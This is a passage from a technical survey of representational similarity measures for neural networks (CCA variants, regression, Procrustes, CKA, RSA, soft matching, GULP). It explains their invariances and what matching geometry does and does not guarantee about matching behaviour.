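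Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps every direction but weights them unequally. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, compared layers during training with their own final state. Many of the canonical correlations were still changing long after performance had levelled off, which suggested that the plain mean gives too much weight to directions the task does not need. PWCCA weights each correlation by

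$$\alpha_i = \sum_j |\langle h_i, x_j\rangle|,$$

where $x_j$ is the $j$th unit of X and $h_i$ is the weighted sum $Xw_i$ scaled to unit length. The weights in the example are 20 and 2, so the score is 20/22, or about 0.91. They come from X alone, so exchanging the two networks can change the score.

### Predicting one system from the other

Linear regression fits a matrix $B$ that predicts Y's activations from X's, and reports the share of variance it explains:

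$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\min_B \|Y - XB\|_F^2}{\|Y\|_F^2}.$$

X predicts unit a perfectly and unit c not at all, so $R^2$ is 400/404, or 99%. Kornblith and colleagues show that $R^2$ is PWCCA with the correlations squared and the absolute values in the weights replaced by squares. Any invertible linear map of the predictor leaves $R^2$ unchanged, because $B$ can compensate for it. Stretching the target can change $R^2$, because it changes how much each direction contributes to the total variance.

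Neuroscientists call this approach linear predictivity when they use a network's activations to predict neurons or voxels. They often average over neurons instead of pooling the variance, which can change the result considerably. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2026) averages the correlation between predicted and actual activity over the target's units. In the example, this gives 1 for unit a and 0 for unit c, with a mean of 0.5. But if Y is rotated by 45 degrees, both of its units consist mostly of a, and the mean rises to 0.995. The averaged version therefore depends on the target's axes, unlike the pooled version.

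### Procrustes distance and shape metrics

Procrustes distance allows only a rotation or reflection. One centres both matrices, scales each so that its squared entries sum to 1, and finds the orthogonal matrix $Q$ that brings them closest:

$$d^2 = \min_{Q}\|X - YQ\|_F^2 = 2 - 2\|X^\top Y\|_* .$$

The nuclear norm $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. The right-hand form also works for layers of different widths. The squared distance in the example is $2 - 2(400/404)$, about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 2.

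The Procrustes similarity $\|X^\top Y\|_*$ is the sum of the singular values of $X^\top Y$. Linear CKA sums their squares instead, so it gives more weight to large components. The mismatch between b and c lowers CKA by 0.01% of its maximum and the Procrustes similarity by 1%.

*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* places Procrustes distance and CCA in a single family. Each measure in the family preprocesses the activations, then takes the smallest distance or angle that any alignment in an allowed set can achieve. The alignments must preserve distances and form a group, meaning that undoing any alignment or combining any two gives another alignment in the set. With centring and rotations, the angle between X and Y is 8.1 degrees. If the activations are also whitened, which rescales every principal component to equal variance, the angle becomes the arccosine of the mean canonical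 correlation, which is 60 degrees. Partial whitening gives angles in between. Much of the disagreement between Procrustes and CCA therefore comes from how much weight they give to low-variance components.

### Matching single units

The strictest choice of alignments allows only reordering, so that each unit in one network must pair with a single unit in the other. This requires layers of equal width. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, remove that restriction by letting units split their matches. Each of X's $p_1$ units distributes a total weight of $1/p_1$ over Y's units, and each of Y's $p_2$ units receives a total of $1/p_2$. With $P_{ij}$ for the weight between unit $i$ of X and unit $j$ of Y, the soft matching score is

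$$s = \max_P \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,\mathrm{corr}(x_i, y_j).$$

For layers of equal width, this is the average correlation under the best one-to-one pairing. X and Y score 0.5, because a is in both, while b and c have no match. The earlier mug-and-bowl networks A and B, which differ only by a 45-degree rotation, score about 0.63, although they are identical under CKA, CCA and Procrustes.

Khosla and Williams give a functional reason to care about the axes. Many networks apply a rectifier (ReLU), which sets negative values to zero, to each unit separately. Suppose two units have values (1, −1). The rectifier turns these into (1, 0). Rotating the original values by 45 degrees gives (1.41, 0), which the rectifier doesn't change, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). So a rotation before the rectifier can change what the network computes. The next layer's weights can undo a rotation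 only if it comes after the rectifier.

They also tested whether trained networks share preferred axes by gradually rotating one network's activations towards a random set of axes and recomputing the similarity score at each step. The score fell steadily in both early and late layers, whether the two networks differed in their random starting weights, architecture or training data. Individual units therefore recur across networks more often than expected by chance. This doesn't show that two networks with different axes must behave differently, since different units can support the same outputs.

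### The invariances side by side

The table lists the changes that leave each score the same. If an entry names X or Y, the score stays the same only when the change is made to that network.

| Measure | Permutation | Rotation | Uniform scaling | Any invertible linear map | Score for X and Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | yes | yes | yes | yes | 0.5 |
| SVCCA | yes | yes | yes | only if the retained directions stay the same | 1 |
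| PWCCA, weights from X | yes | Y only | yes | Y only | 0.91 |
| Regression of Y on X, pooled | yes | yes | yes | X only | 0.99 |
| Procrustes, normalised | yes | yes | yes | no | squared distance 0.02 |
| Linear CKA | yes | yes | yes | no | 0.9999 |
| RSA, Euclidean distances, Pearson | yes | yes | yes | no | 0.99995 |
| Soft matching correlation | yes | no | yes | no | 0.5 |

The order of X's units cannot affect PWCCA because its weights are sums over all of those units, although Klabunde and colleagues list the measure as sensitive to permutation.

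### When a layer has as many units as there are inputs

Kornblith and colleagues prove that a measure invariant to every invertible linear map cannot distinguish between wide layers. Let $X$ and $Y$ each have $n$ linearly independent rows and $p \geq n$ columns. Appending $p - n$ suitable rows to each gives square, invertible matrices $X'$ and $Y'$. The matrix $A = X'^{-1}Y'$ is then invertible and satisfies $X'A = Y'$, and the first $n$ rows of this equation give $XA = Y$. Because the measure scores $X$ and $XA$ alike, it must give $X$ and $Y$ the same score against any third representation, even if one layer is trained and the other is random.

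Centring lowers the threshold by one, because the entries in each column must then sum to zero, so four inputs allow only three independent directions. Suppose network X gains a third unit whose activations are a thousandth of c's, and network Y gains one whose activations are a thousandth of b's. All three canonical correlations become 1, so mean CCA jumps from 0.5 to 1, while linear CKA stays at 0.9999.

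Scores rise well before this limit. Two unrelated random layers of 500 units have an expected mean squared canonical correlation of 0.5 on 1,001 inputs. Wu and colleagues left SVCCA and PWCCA out of their comparison of brain regions because the number of voxels was large relative to the number of pictures, which had inflated the scores. Regression has the same weakness when the predictor has many dimensions, so researchers usually test it on inputs they did not use to fit it.

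Kornblith and colleagues also ran their layer-matching test on the other measures. A measure succeeds on a layer if it gives the highest similarity score to the corresponding layer of a network trained from another random start. They tested small convolutional image classifiers and the encoders of Transformers trained to translate English into German. The Transformer results below are ranges across the four points in each sublayer where they recorded activations.

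| Measure | Convolutional networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 1.4% | 85.3–94.9% |
| Mean squared CCA | 10.6% | 87.8–95.3% |
| SVCCA, mean | 9.9% | 75.9–89.5% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% | 87.0–96.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% | 36.9–83.7% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 73.6–95.6% |

Random guessing among the nine candidate layers of a convolutional network would succeed about 11% of the time, so the CCA family did at best slightly better than chance. Mean CCA did much worse, probably because the early layers have thousands of units and so look similar to almost any layer. In the Transformer test, which used layers of equal width and 75,804 tokens (words or pieces of words), mean squared CCA beat linear CKA at three of the four recording points. CCA's failure on the convolutional networks therefore seems to come largely from unequal widths and too few inputs, and it doesn't show that CKA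 is the better measure everywhere.

A second argument against ignoring stretches doesn't depend on width. Gradient descent learns fastest along directions with large variance, so stretching a layer's activations changes what the later layers learn, even if some setting of their weights could cancel it. Scale also carries structure that recurs across networks. In the Transformers, CKA showed an alternating pattern between two kinds of sublayer after an operation that rescales each channel. CCA gave identical scores before and after that operation, so it could not show the pattern.

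### The triangle inequality

A distance satisfies the triangle inequality if $d(X,Y) \leq d(X,Z) + d(Z,Y)$ for every $Z$. Two networks that are both close to a third must then be fairly close to each other. Researchers rely on this when they cluster networks, or when they infer that two models are alike because both resemble a reference model.

One minus CKA does not satisfy the triangle inequality. Suppose that network X has a single unit for size, Y has a single unit for colour, and Z has both, with equal variance and no correlation between them. CKA is 0.71 between X and Z, 0.71 between Z and Y, and 0 between X and Y. The distance from X to Y is therefore 1, while the distances from X to Z and from Z to Y add up to only 0.58. Regression can mislead in the same way, because Z predicts both X and Y perfectly, but X and Y do not predict each other at all.

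*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* repairs CKA by taking its arccosine, which is the angle between the two centred Gram matrices. The angles in this example are 45, 45 and 90 degrees, which satisfy the triangle inequality exactly, since the two smaller angles add up to the largest. The inequality also limits how much two networks can differ when both are similar to a third. If each has a CKA of 0.9 with the third, their CKA with each other must be at least 0.62. Taking the arccosine doesn't change which of two pairs is more similar, so it makes no difference in a study that only ranks pairs.

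Violations also occur in real data. The same paper measured dissimilarity as one minus the cosine of the Procrustes angle, which is equivalent to a fully regularised form of CCA. It found violations for 17 of 1,128 pairs of mouse brain regions and for about 10% of 100,000 pairs of artificial networks compared at their first layer. RSA with Spearman correlation produced violations for 14 of the 1,128 brain pairs.

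### Choosing what to ignore

Wu and colleagues compared seven measures on 35 image models from six families, which differed in architecture or in whether training used labels. They scored each measure by subtracting the average similarity between families from the average within families and dividing by the pooled standard deviation. RSA scored highest (3.95), followed by linear CKA (3.91), soft matching (3.59), Procrustes (2.96), linear predictivity (2.09), PWCCA (1.55) and SVCCA (1.02). Among the methods that fit a mapping from one network to another, more flexible mappings separated the families less well.

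Khosla and Williams found a similar contrast when they compared four image classifiers with human brain scans. Linear predictivity ranked the models in much the same order for three visual pathways. Soft matching gave higher scores for the ventral pathway, which supports object recognition, and scored convolutional networks above Transformers there.

These results show which measures are sensitive to architecture, training and anatomy, but sensitivity isn't always desirable, because a measure of functional similarity should not separate two families of models that compute the same function by different means. Which measures best track behaviour has to be tested separately.

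Choosing an invariance means assuming that certain differences do not matter, and that assumption must be justified by how the rest of the system uses the activations. Even permutation is harmless only because each network's readout matches its own ordering of the units.

A measure that ignores uniform scaling is reasonable for someone who cares only about a classifier's labels, but not for someone who uses its probabilities. Suppose the classifier's last hidden layer feeds a linear output layer with no offsets, and a softmax converts the outputs into probabilities. Doubling the hidden activations never changes the top label, but it can raise that label's probability from 73% to 88%.

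Ignoring every invertible linear map makes the most sense when an experimenter trains a new linear readout for each network. Even then, a penalty on large weights makes directions with little variance harder to read out, so stretching a representation can change the readout's performance, although rotating it does not.

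## What matching geometry guarantees

An argument from matching geometry to matching behaviour needs four premises:

1. The centred Gram matrices of the two representations match on the tested inputs, up to one overall scale factor.
2. On those inputs, one representation is therefore a rotated, shifted and rescaled copy of the other. A linear decoder with a suitably scaled penalty on its squared weights, trained on the same labels, makes the same predictions from both.
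3. The networks' own readouts correspond in the same way, so each readout gives the same answer on its own version of the activations.
4. The tested inputs stand for all inputs.

If all four premises hold, the networks behave alike. The second premise follows from the first by algebra. The third is about the readouts and the fourth about untested inputs, and the Gram matrices contain neither.

### From equal Gram matrices to equal decoders

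Linear CKA between two matrices $X$ and $Y$ with centred columns is the cosine between their Gram matrices, so it equals 1 exactly when $YY^\top = c^2 XX^\top$ for some positive $c$. In that case, $Y = cXQ$ for some orthogonal matrix $Q$.

The singular value decomposition $X = USV^\top$ shows why. $U$ gives the inputs' normalised positions along the principal components, $S$ gives the components' sizes, and $V$ gives their directions in activation space. Since $XX^\top = US^2U^\top$, the Gram matrix determines $U$ and $S$ but does not determine $V$. $Y$ must therefore equal $cUSW^\top$ for some set of directions $W$, and $Q = VW^\top$ turns one set of directions into the other. (If the layers differ in width, padding the narrower one with columns of zeros makes the widths equal.) Undoing the centring adds the same shift to every row.

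A decoder with weights $w$ on the first network has outputs $Xw$. The weights $v = Q^\top w/c$ give the same outputs on the second network, because $Yv = cXQQ^\top w/c = Xw$. In the mug-and-bowl networks, where B is a rotated copy of A, the rule "unit 1 exceeds 1.5" on A becomes "0.71 times unit 1 plus 0.71 times unit 2 exceeds 1.5" on B.

Whether training finds the equivalent decoder depends on the penalty. The two sets of weights satisfy $\|v\|^2 = \|w\|^2/c^2$, so a penalty of $\lambda\|w\|^2$ for the first network corresponds to $c^2\lambda\|v\|^2$ for the second. With that adjustment, equivalent decoders have equal training losses, so the best decoder for one network is equivalent to the best for the other. This holds for least squares, logistic regression and support vector machines, because their losses depend on the weights only through the outputs.

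Without the adjustment, the predictions can differ. Suppose a layer has one unit with variance 1, and its output is used in a ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on squared weights. With $\lambda = 1$, the penalty shrinks the predictions to half their unpenalised size. If the second network's unit responds twice as strongly, the same penalty shrinks them only to 80%, and $\lambda$ must be 4 to shrink them to half.

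The kind of penalty also matters. A penalty on the sum of absolute weights, which favours decoders that use few units, is not invariant to rotation. For the rule above, this penalty is 1 on A and 1.41 on B. A sparse decoder may therefore learn different things from two networks with identical geometry.

According to *Cognitive computational neuroscience* (2018), the main methods for testing models of brain representations treat two sets of features as equivalent if they have the same second moment, which is essentially the table of inner products between inputs. The stated reason is that such features give downstream regions the same information. The algebra supports the claim that a downstream region could extract the same information from either set, but not that any particular region does.

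### The readouts need not correspond

Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Updates*, calls a measure "representation-only" if it depends only on two sets of activations for the same inputs. RSA, CKA and SVCCA are all representation-only. Their scores do not depend on the networks' readouts, so CKA is 1 for two identical layers even if their yes-or-no readouts always give opposite answers.

Sweeney's theorem describes how training would change a readout. For a linear output layer, the gradient on one example is the product of the activation vector $a$ and the error vector $e$, which is the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer. The inner product between the gradients of two examples is therefore $(a^\top a')(e^\top e')$. Suppose two tasks share an encoder and a master list of labels, but one uses only the animal labels and the other only the vehicle labels. Their error vectors have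 no non-zero entries in common, so $e^\top e' = 0$, and the two tasks would change the output layer in perpendicular directions even if their activations were identical. Sweeney concludes that no function of CKA can recover how similarly two tasks would change the output layer, and proves the same for RSA and SVCCA.

Sweeney tested whether activation similarity could pick the source task whose training would transfer best to a target task in a language model. Sweeney kept the prompt fixed and varied only the word that the model had to produce as a label, so the activations were the same for every task. Activation similarity picked the best source 20% of the time, no better than chance, while a measure that also used the errors picked it 66.7% of the time. When the tasks were different domains of natural text, activation similarity was competitive. Ignoring the errors therefore matters most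 when tasks differ in their labels rather than their inputs.

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear steps between them. It shows analytically that two such networks can have similar representations but dissimilar functions, or the reverse.

Training does establish the third premise in one special case, when the compared layer is the last hidden layer, both readouts are linear, and training has brought both to the unique optimum for the same labels, with penalties scaled as above. The readouts are then the decoders of the second premise, so they agree on the training inputs if the geometry matches on those inputs. This argument doesn't extend to earlier layers, because their readouts contain further nonlinear layers that can fit the same labels in many ways, and matching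 geometry doesn't ensure that two networks learn corresponding solutions.

### The tested inputs may not stand for the rest

For sufficiently simple networks, a match on a finite set of inputs guarantees a match on every input. If both layers are affine functions of a $d$-dimensional input (a matrix multiplication plus an offset), $d+1$ inputs that don't all lie in one hyperplane are enough. Deep networks have no such general guarantee. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) therefore treats a CKA score as certifying similarity only on the sampled inputs, unless those inputs determine the functions being compared.

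Two unrelated random layers can match closely on one set of inputs without matching on new ones. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* reports an ordinary CKA of 0.976 for such layers, with 200 inputs and 8,192 units. Their Gram matrices nearly match on those inputs, so the second premise nearly holds as well. Whatever the labels are, a ridge decoder trained on those 200 inputs returns the same slightly shrunken labels from either layer. On a new input, the two decoders' predictions are unrelated. Debiasing lowers the CKA to 0.001, which correctly indicates that the match does not extend to new inputs from the same source.

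Even a debiased similarity score cannot guarantee matching behaviour on inputs of a different kind from those used to compute it. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on the MNIST handwritten digits. Some had an extra training loss that made their hidden units specialise in particular digits. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5%. Compared with the ordinary networks, the specialised ones scored 0.976 on CKA and 0.961 on RSA, no lower than the ordinary networks' baseline scores of 0.976 and 0.958. But on heavily blurred digits, the ordinary networks averaged 31.8% accuracy and the specialised ones 28.2%. The gap is small, though statistically significant over 20 networks of each kind. Computing similarity on blurred digits might have revealed the difference.

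### What a CKA below 1 measures

Real networks almost never have exactly matching geometry, so the argument from exact equality needs to be extended to approximate matches. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) does this for linear decoders.

Let $z$ be a list of target values, one for each of the $n$ inputs. For the first network, choose the weights $w$ that maximise

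$$\frac1n z^\top Xw - \frac12 w^\top G(X)\,w .$$

The first term rewards outputs that vary with the target. The second penalises large weights, and the matrix $G(X)$ determines which weights cost the most. Setting the derivative to zero gives $w^* = \frac1n G(X)^{-1}X^\top z$. The decoder's outputs are then

$$Xw^* = K_X z, \qquad K_X = \frac1n X\,G(X)^{-1}X^\top .$$

The same steps for the second network give weights $v^*$ and outputs $K_Y z$. Harvey and colleagues define the decoding similarity as the inner product of the two sets of outputs:

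$$\langle Xw^*, Yv^*\rangle = z^\top K_X K_Y z .$$

This is the agreement on one task. To average over tasks, draw the targets at random with unit variance and no correlation between the targets of different inputs, so that $\mathbb E[zz^\top] = I$. A single number equals its own trace, and the factors inside a trace can move round in a cycle, so

$$\mathbb E[z^\top K_X K_Y z] = \mathrm{tr}\big(K_X K_Y\,\mathbb E[zz^\top]\big) = \mathrm{tr}(K_X K_Y).$$

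Now let $G(X) = bI$ for some positive $b$, which penalises every weight equally. Then $K_X = XX^\top/(nb)$, a multiple of the centred Gram matrix. Dividing the average agreement by the average size of each network's outputs gives

$$\frac{\mathbb E\langle Xw^*, Yv^*\rangle}{\sqrt{\mathbb E\|Xw^*\|^2\;\mathbb E\|Yv^*\|^2}} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(K_XK_Y)}{\|K_X\|_F\|K_Y\|_F} = \mathrm{CKA}(X,Y),$$

because $b$ cancels. Linear CKA is therefore the normalised average agreement between optimal linear readouts over uncorrelated random tasks.

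"Optimal" refers to this objective, which differs from least squares. With $G(X) = bI$, each unit's weight is its covariance with the target divided by $b$, regardless of correlations between units. Ridge regression approaches this decoder, up to overall scale, as its penalty becomes very large. Other choices of $G$ give other measures. In the table, $C_X = \frac1n X^\top X$ is the covariance matrix of the units, and the last column gives the factor by which the decoder multiplies the part of the target along a principal component with variance $s$.

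| Penalty matrix $G(X)$ | Resulting measure | Factor for a component of variance $s$ |
|---|---|---|
| $bI$ | linear CKA | $s/b$ |
| $C_X$ | mean squared canonical correlation, for layers of equal width | $1$ |
| $C_X + \lambda I$ | GULP distance | $s/(s+\lambda)$ |

CKA and CCA disagree so strongly on the four-input example because their decoders, shown in the last column, treat the target differently. The CKA decoder amplifies the part of the target along the shared unit 100 times more than the part along the weak units b and c, while the CCA decoder treats both parts equally.

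GULP comes from Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *GULP*. They started from decoding, and asked how far apart the predictions of two ridge regressions could be if the experimenter chose the worst possible target of limited size. They prove that the distance is zero exactly when one representation is a rotation or reflection of the other, after centring and scaling both. Their formula is equivalent to the average squared distance between readouts in the framework of Harvey and colleagues:

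$$\mathbb E\|Xw^* - Yv^*\|^2 = \|K_X - K_Y\|_F^2 .$$

This formula is a useful upper limit on the worst-case disagreement, but it can exceed the worst case. It adds up the squared disagreements along every independent direction, whereas the worst case depends only on the largest. In the four-input example without any penalty, the formula gives 2, but no target with a mean square of 1 produces a mean squared disagreement above 1.

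Boix-Adserà and colleagues tested the GULP distance on 37 pretrained image classifiers. They gave 5,000 images random labels, fitted a ridge regression to each network's activations, and measured how much the regressions' predictions differed between networks on 3,000 other images. For each ridge penalty they tried, GULP with the same penalty ranked pairs of networks by this difference better than CKA, CCA or PWCCA. Random labels are the uncorrelated tasks that GULP's formula averages over, so the test favoured it. In preliminary experiments, GULP failed to predict generalisation when they replaced linear regression with logistic regression.

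### Why the average says little about one task

When the target is unit b of the four-input example, X's decoder reproduces b's pattern, but Y's decoder outputs zero for every input because neither of Y's units covaries with b. The two decoders' agreement on this task is 0, although the CKA between X and Y is 0.9999.

Harvey and colleagues show how to find the tasks with the most and least agreement. Among targets of length 1, the highest and lowest values of $z^\top K_XK_Yz$ are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of

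$$\tfrac12\,(K_XK_Y + K_YK_X).$$

The expression is symmetrised because the antisymmetric part of a matrix contributes nothing to $z^\top(\cdot)z$. For the four-input example with $b = 1$ in the CKA penalty, the eigenvalues are 10,000, 0, 0 and 0. All the agreement comes from unit a.

The smallest eigenvalue can even be negative. Suppose each network has a single unit, and the two units correlate at 0.9, so that CKA is 0.81. The target is the difference between the two units' activations, each scaled to variance 1. It correlates at +0.22 with one unit and −0.22 with the other. The decoders therefore give their units weights with opposite signs, and their outputs correlate at −0.9. Both decoders are weak, since each explains only 5% of the target's variance.

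A high CKA does limit the disagreement on every single task. If we scale $K_X$ and $K_Y$ so that their squared entries each sum to 1, then for any target of length 1 the two readouts differ by at most

$$\|(K_X - K_Y)z\| \le \|K_X - K_Y\|_F = \sqrt{2 - 2\,\mathrm{CKA}} .$$

This limit is the same for every task, but the readouts are much smaller for some tasks than for others. In the four-input example, the limit is 0.014. The readout for target a has length 1.00, so the two networks must agree closely on it. X's readout for target b has length 0.01, so Y can satisfy the limit while carrying no information about b.

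Random tasks also differ from the tasks people care about. Real labels tend to be similar for similar inputs, but requiring $\mathbb E[zz^\top] = I$ gives even two nearly identical photographs uncorrelated targets. Harvey and colleagues allow for this by replacing the identity matrix with a matrix $K_z = \mathbb E[zz^\top]$ of correlations between targets, which makes the average agreement $\mathrm{tr}(K_XK_zK_Y)$. A researcher could choose $K_z$ to average only over tasks that change smoothly with the input. If $K_z = zz^\top$, the average covers only one task and the formula reduces to $z^\top K_XK_Yz$.

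*Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?* (2026) compared eight pretrained vision models on a single task, using a probe to recover a continuous geometric measurement from each model's activations. Over the 28 pairs of models, CKA showed no detectable relation to the difference in probe accuracy (Spearman correlation 0.03). DINOv2 and DINOv3 had a CKA of 0.881 but differed by 0.033 in the share of variance the probe explained. SigLIP 2 and CLIP had a CKA of 0.412 but differed by 0.008. This was a demanding test for CKA because many of the models reached nearly the same accuracy, so there was little difference to predict.

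### Procrustes distance and decoding distance

Procrustes distance is not an average over tasks, but it constrains one. To state the connection, Harvey and colleagues first transform the activations to $\tilde X = \frac{1}{\sqrt n}XG(X)^{-1/2}$, so that $\tilde X\tilde X^\top = K_X$, and treat $Y$ likewise. Let $P$ be the Procrustes distance between $\tilde X$ and $\tilde Y$, and let $D^2 = \mathbb E\|Xw^* - Yv^*\|^2$ be the average squared decoding distance. The bounds also depend on how many directions the difference between the two kernel matrices occupies. If $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $K_X - K_Y$, its participation ratio is

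$$\mathcal R_\Delta = \frac{\left(\sum_i|\lambda_i|\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2} .$$

If both kernel matrices have trace 1, the bounds are

$$\frac{P^4}{\mathcal R_\Delta} \;\le\; D^2 \;\le\; \frac{4P^2 - P^4}{\mathcal R_\Delta} .$$

The proof uses the nuclear norm $N = \sum_i|\lambda_i|$, which equals $\sqrt{\mathcal R_\Delta}\,D$ by the definition of the participation ratio. An inequality due to Powers and Størmer gives the left-hand bound, $P^2 \le N$. The right-hand bound adapts an inequality from quantum information theory, where physicists describe states with matrices of the same kind. It gives $N^2 \le 4 - (2 - P^2)^2 = 4P^2 - P^4$.

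A small Procrustes distance therefore guarantees a small average decoding distance. With equal traces, $\mathcal R_\Delta$ is at least 2, so $D^2$ is at most $2P^2$. In the four-input example, with the CKA penalty scaled to give trace 1, the squared Procrustes distance is 0.02. The bounds then put $D^2$ between about 0.0002 and 0.039, and its actual value is 0.0002. The guarantee still covers only the average, since Y again carries no information about target b.

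The reverse guarantee weakens as the difference spreads over more directions. For $D = 0.1$, the squared Procrustes distance, which has a maximum of 2, is at most 0.14 when $\mathcal R_\Delta = 2$ but can be anywhere from 0.27 to 1 when $\mathcal R_\Delta = 100$. For this reason, Harvey and colleagues call Procrustes distance the stricter measure.

Part of that strictness comes from the size of the readouts. Suppose each representation has 50 components of equal variance, and the two have no component in common. The squared Procrustes distance is 2, the maximum, while $D^2$ is only 0.04. The decoders don't agree at all, but $D^2$ is small because each network's own readouts have an average squared length of only 0.02. CKA, which divides by the size of the readouts, is 0 for this pair. A small decoding distance therefore indicates agreement only if it is small relative to the size of the readouts.

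### Equal information as a definition of similarity

Linear decoders are only one way to use a representation. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, start from a definition that covers every possible decoder. They call two representations $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ functionally similar for a task with label $T$ if

$$I(Z_2;\,T \mid Z_1) = I(Z_1;\,T \mid Z_2) = 0 .$$

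The conditional mutual information $I(Z_2; T \mid Z_1)$ is the amount of information $Z_2$ adds about the label $T$ once $Z_1$ is known. When both this and $I(Z_1; T \mid Z_2)$ are zero, each representation contains all the information about the label that the other contains. Representational similarity is the same condition with the input in place of the label.

Representational similarity is then sufficient for functional similarity on every task whose label is a function of the input. If $Z_2$ adds no information about the input beyond what $Z_1$ provides, it also adds none about anything computed from the input. But functional similarity does not require representational similarity, because two networks can keep the same information about the label and differ in what else they keep. For example, two networks may both sort animals from crockery while only one also encodes which animal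 was shown.

By the same reasoning, tasks form a hierarchy. Two representations that are functionally similar for naming dog breeds are also functionally similar for any coarser label that depends only on the breed, such as whether the breed is large or small. Reconstructing the input is the finest task, so representations that are functionally similar for it are functionally similar for every other task. Almudévar and Ortega checked this on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes of photographs fall into 20 broader groups. With the same encoders, functional similarity was at least as high on the broad groups as on the fine classes, apart from rare exceptions near the top of the scale that they attribute to noise in training.

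In this form the definition has little to do with geometry. Any two encoders that give every input its own activation pattern contain complete information about the input, so they count as representationally similar even if one is trained and the other is random. Almudévar and Ortega therefore turn to usable information, which counts only what a chosen family of decoders $\mathcal V$ can extract. It is the reduction in prediction loss that the best decoder in the family achieves by seeing the representation:

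$$I_{\mathcal V}(Z \to T) = H_{\mathcal V}(T \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(T \mid Z).$$

Here $H_{\mathcal V}$ is the lowest average cross-entropy loss (the usual training loss for classifiers) that any decoder in $\mathcal V$ can reach, with or without access to $Z$. Suppose two independent units each take the values +1 and −1 equally often, and the label indicates whether they are equal. The units determine the label completely, so they carry one bit of information about it, but the usable information for linear decoders is zero.

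Almudévar and Ortega compare two representations by measuring how much of each one's variance a map in $\mathcal V$ can reconstruct from the other, and they take the lower of the two values as the score. Enlarging $\mathcal V$ never lowers this score. If $\mathcal V$ contains the rotations and rescalings, a perfect score is the condition in the second premise. In their experiments on fully connected image classifiers, the score for this family tracked linear CKA ($R^2 = 0.937$) and RSA ($R^2 = 0.912$) closely, and SVCCA ($R^2 = 0.650$) less closely. This relation is empirical, and they don't claim that CKA is exactly an estimate of usable information.

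The sufficiency theorem is consistent with the earlier example of identical layers whose readouts always disagree, because the theorem concerns what the best possible readouts could do. Almudévar and Ortega state that functional similarity doesn't require arbitrary readouts to make identical predictions. The identical layers count as functionally similar for every task, but their two readouts perform opposite tasks. If both readouts were optimal for the same labels, each would output the true probability of every label given its layer's activations. Functional similarity makes those probabilities equal, so the outputs would agree. Optimal readouts for the same labels thus supply the third premise. Whether real readouts come close to optimal is a separate question about training.

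The theorem also requires that each representation can reconstruct the other without loss. In the four-input example, a rotation with rescaling reconstructs 98% of either network's variance from the other, but the missing 2% includes everything that Y would need to perform task b.

Almudévar and Ortega examined imperfect matches by comparing 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image models. For each pair, they trained a small map from one network's layer into the other network's readout, and counted the pair as functionally similar if the combined network kept more than 95% of the original accuracy. As the reconstruction score approached 1, so did the share of pairs that passed. Many pairs with low scores also passed, as one would expect if representational similarity is sufficient but not necessary for functional similarity. All the models were supervised image classifiers, and none was a Transformer.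 The test also used one network's readout on both sets of activations, so it shows that one layer could replace another, but not that the two original networks gave the same answers.

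## High similarity with different outputs: information in small-variance directions

Two networks can have nearly identical geometry and still give unrelated answers if their outputs depend on directions with little variance. This happens in the four-input example if we add readouts so that network X answers "yes" when unit b is positive and network Y answers "yes" when unit c is positive.

| Input | a (both networks) | b (X only) | c (Y only) | X's answer | Y's answer |
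|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 10 | −1 | −1 | no | no |
| 3 | −10 | 1 | −1 | yes | no |
| 4 | −10 | −1 | 1 | no | yes |

The networks agree on two of the four inputs, which is chance level, although their linear CKA is 0.9999. If a has $r$ times the variance of b and of c, the CKA is $r^2/(r^2+1)$, which is already 0.99 at $r = 10$. A stricter CKA threshold would not rule out such cases, because a large enough $r$ puts the score above any threshold below 1 while the agreement stays at one half.

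Copying one network's readout to the other doesn't remove the disagreement here, although it would if the two layers were identical and had opposite readouts. Neither of Y's units covaries with b, so the decoding similarity on this task is zero. Even the best linear classifier on Y's units reproduces only three of X's four answers.

A nonlinear decoder can recover b from Y, because b equals c multiplied by the sign of a. Two rectified units are enough, since they can compute an absolute value and $|a/10 + c| - 1$ equals b on all four inputs. But this depends on the choice of inputs. With eight inputs, one for each combination of signs of a, b and c, CKA is still 0.9999, but Y contains no information about b, so no decoder could recover it.

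### How the largest components dominate

CKA weights each match between components by the product of their variances. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, worked out what this implies when a single component changes. They took a dataset, replaced the inputs' positions along principal component $k$ with random noise of the same variance, and compared the result with the original. If $\lambda_i$ are the variances of the components, then

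$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx 1 - \frac{\lambda_k^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}, \qquad \text{Procrustes similarity} \approx 1 - \frac{\lambda_k}{\sum_i \lambda_i}.$$

CKA falls in proportion to the square of the component's variance, and Procrustes similarity falls in proportion to the variance. Scores on five sets of recordings from monkeys closely followed both formulas.

The same reasoning applies when many components change at once. Suppose a layer has 100 components with variances 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/100. Replacing the 90 smallest with unrelated noise leaves CKA at about 0.95 but lowers the Procrustes similarity to about 0.56. Any output that depends on those 90 components could then be completely different.

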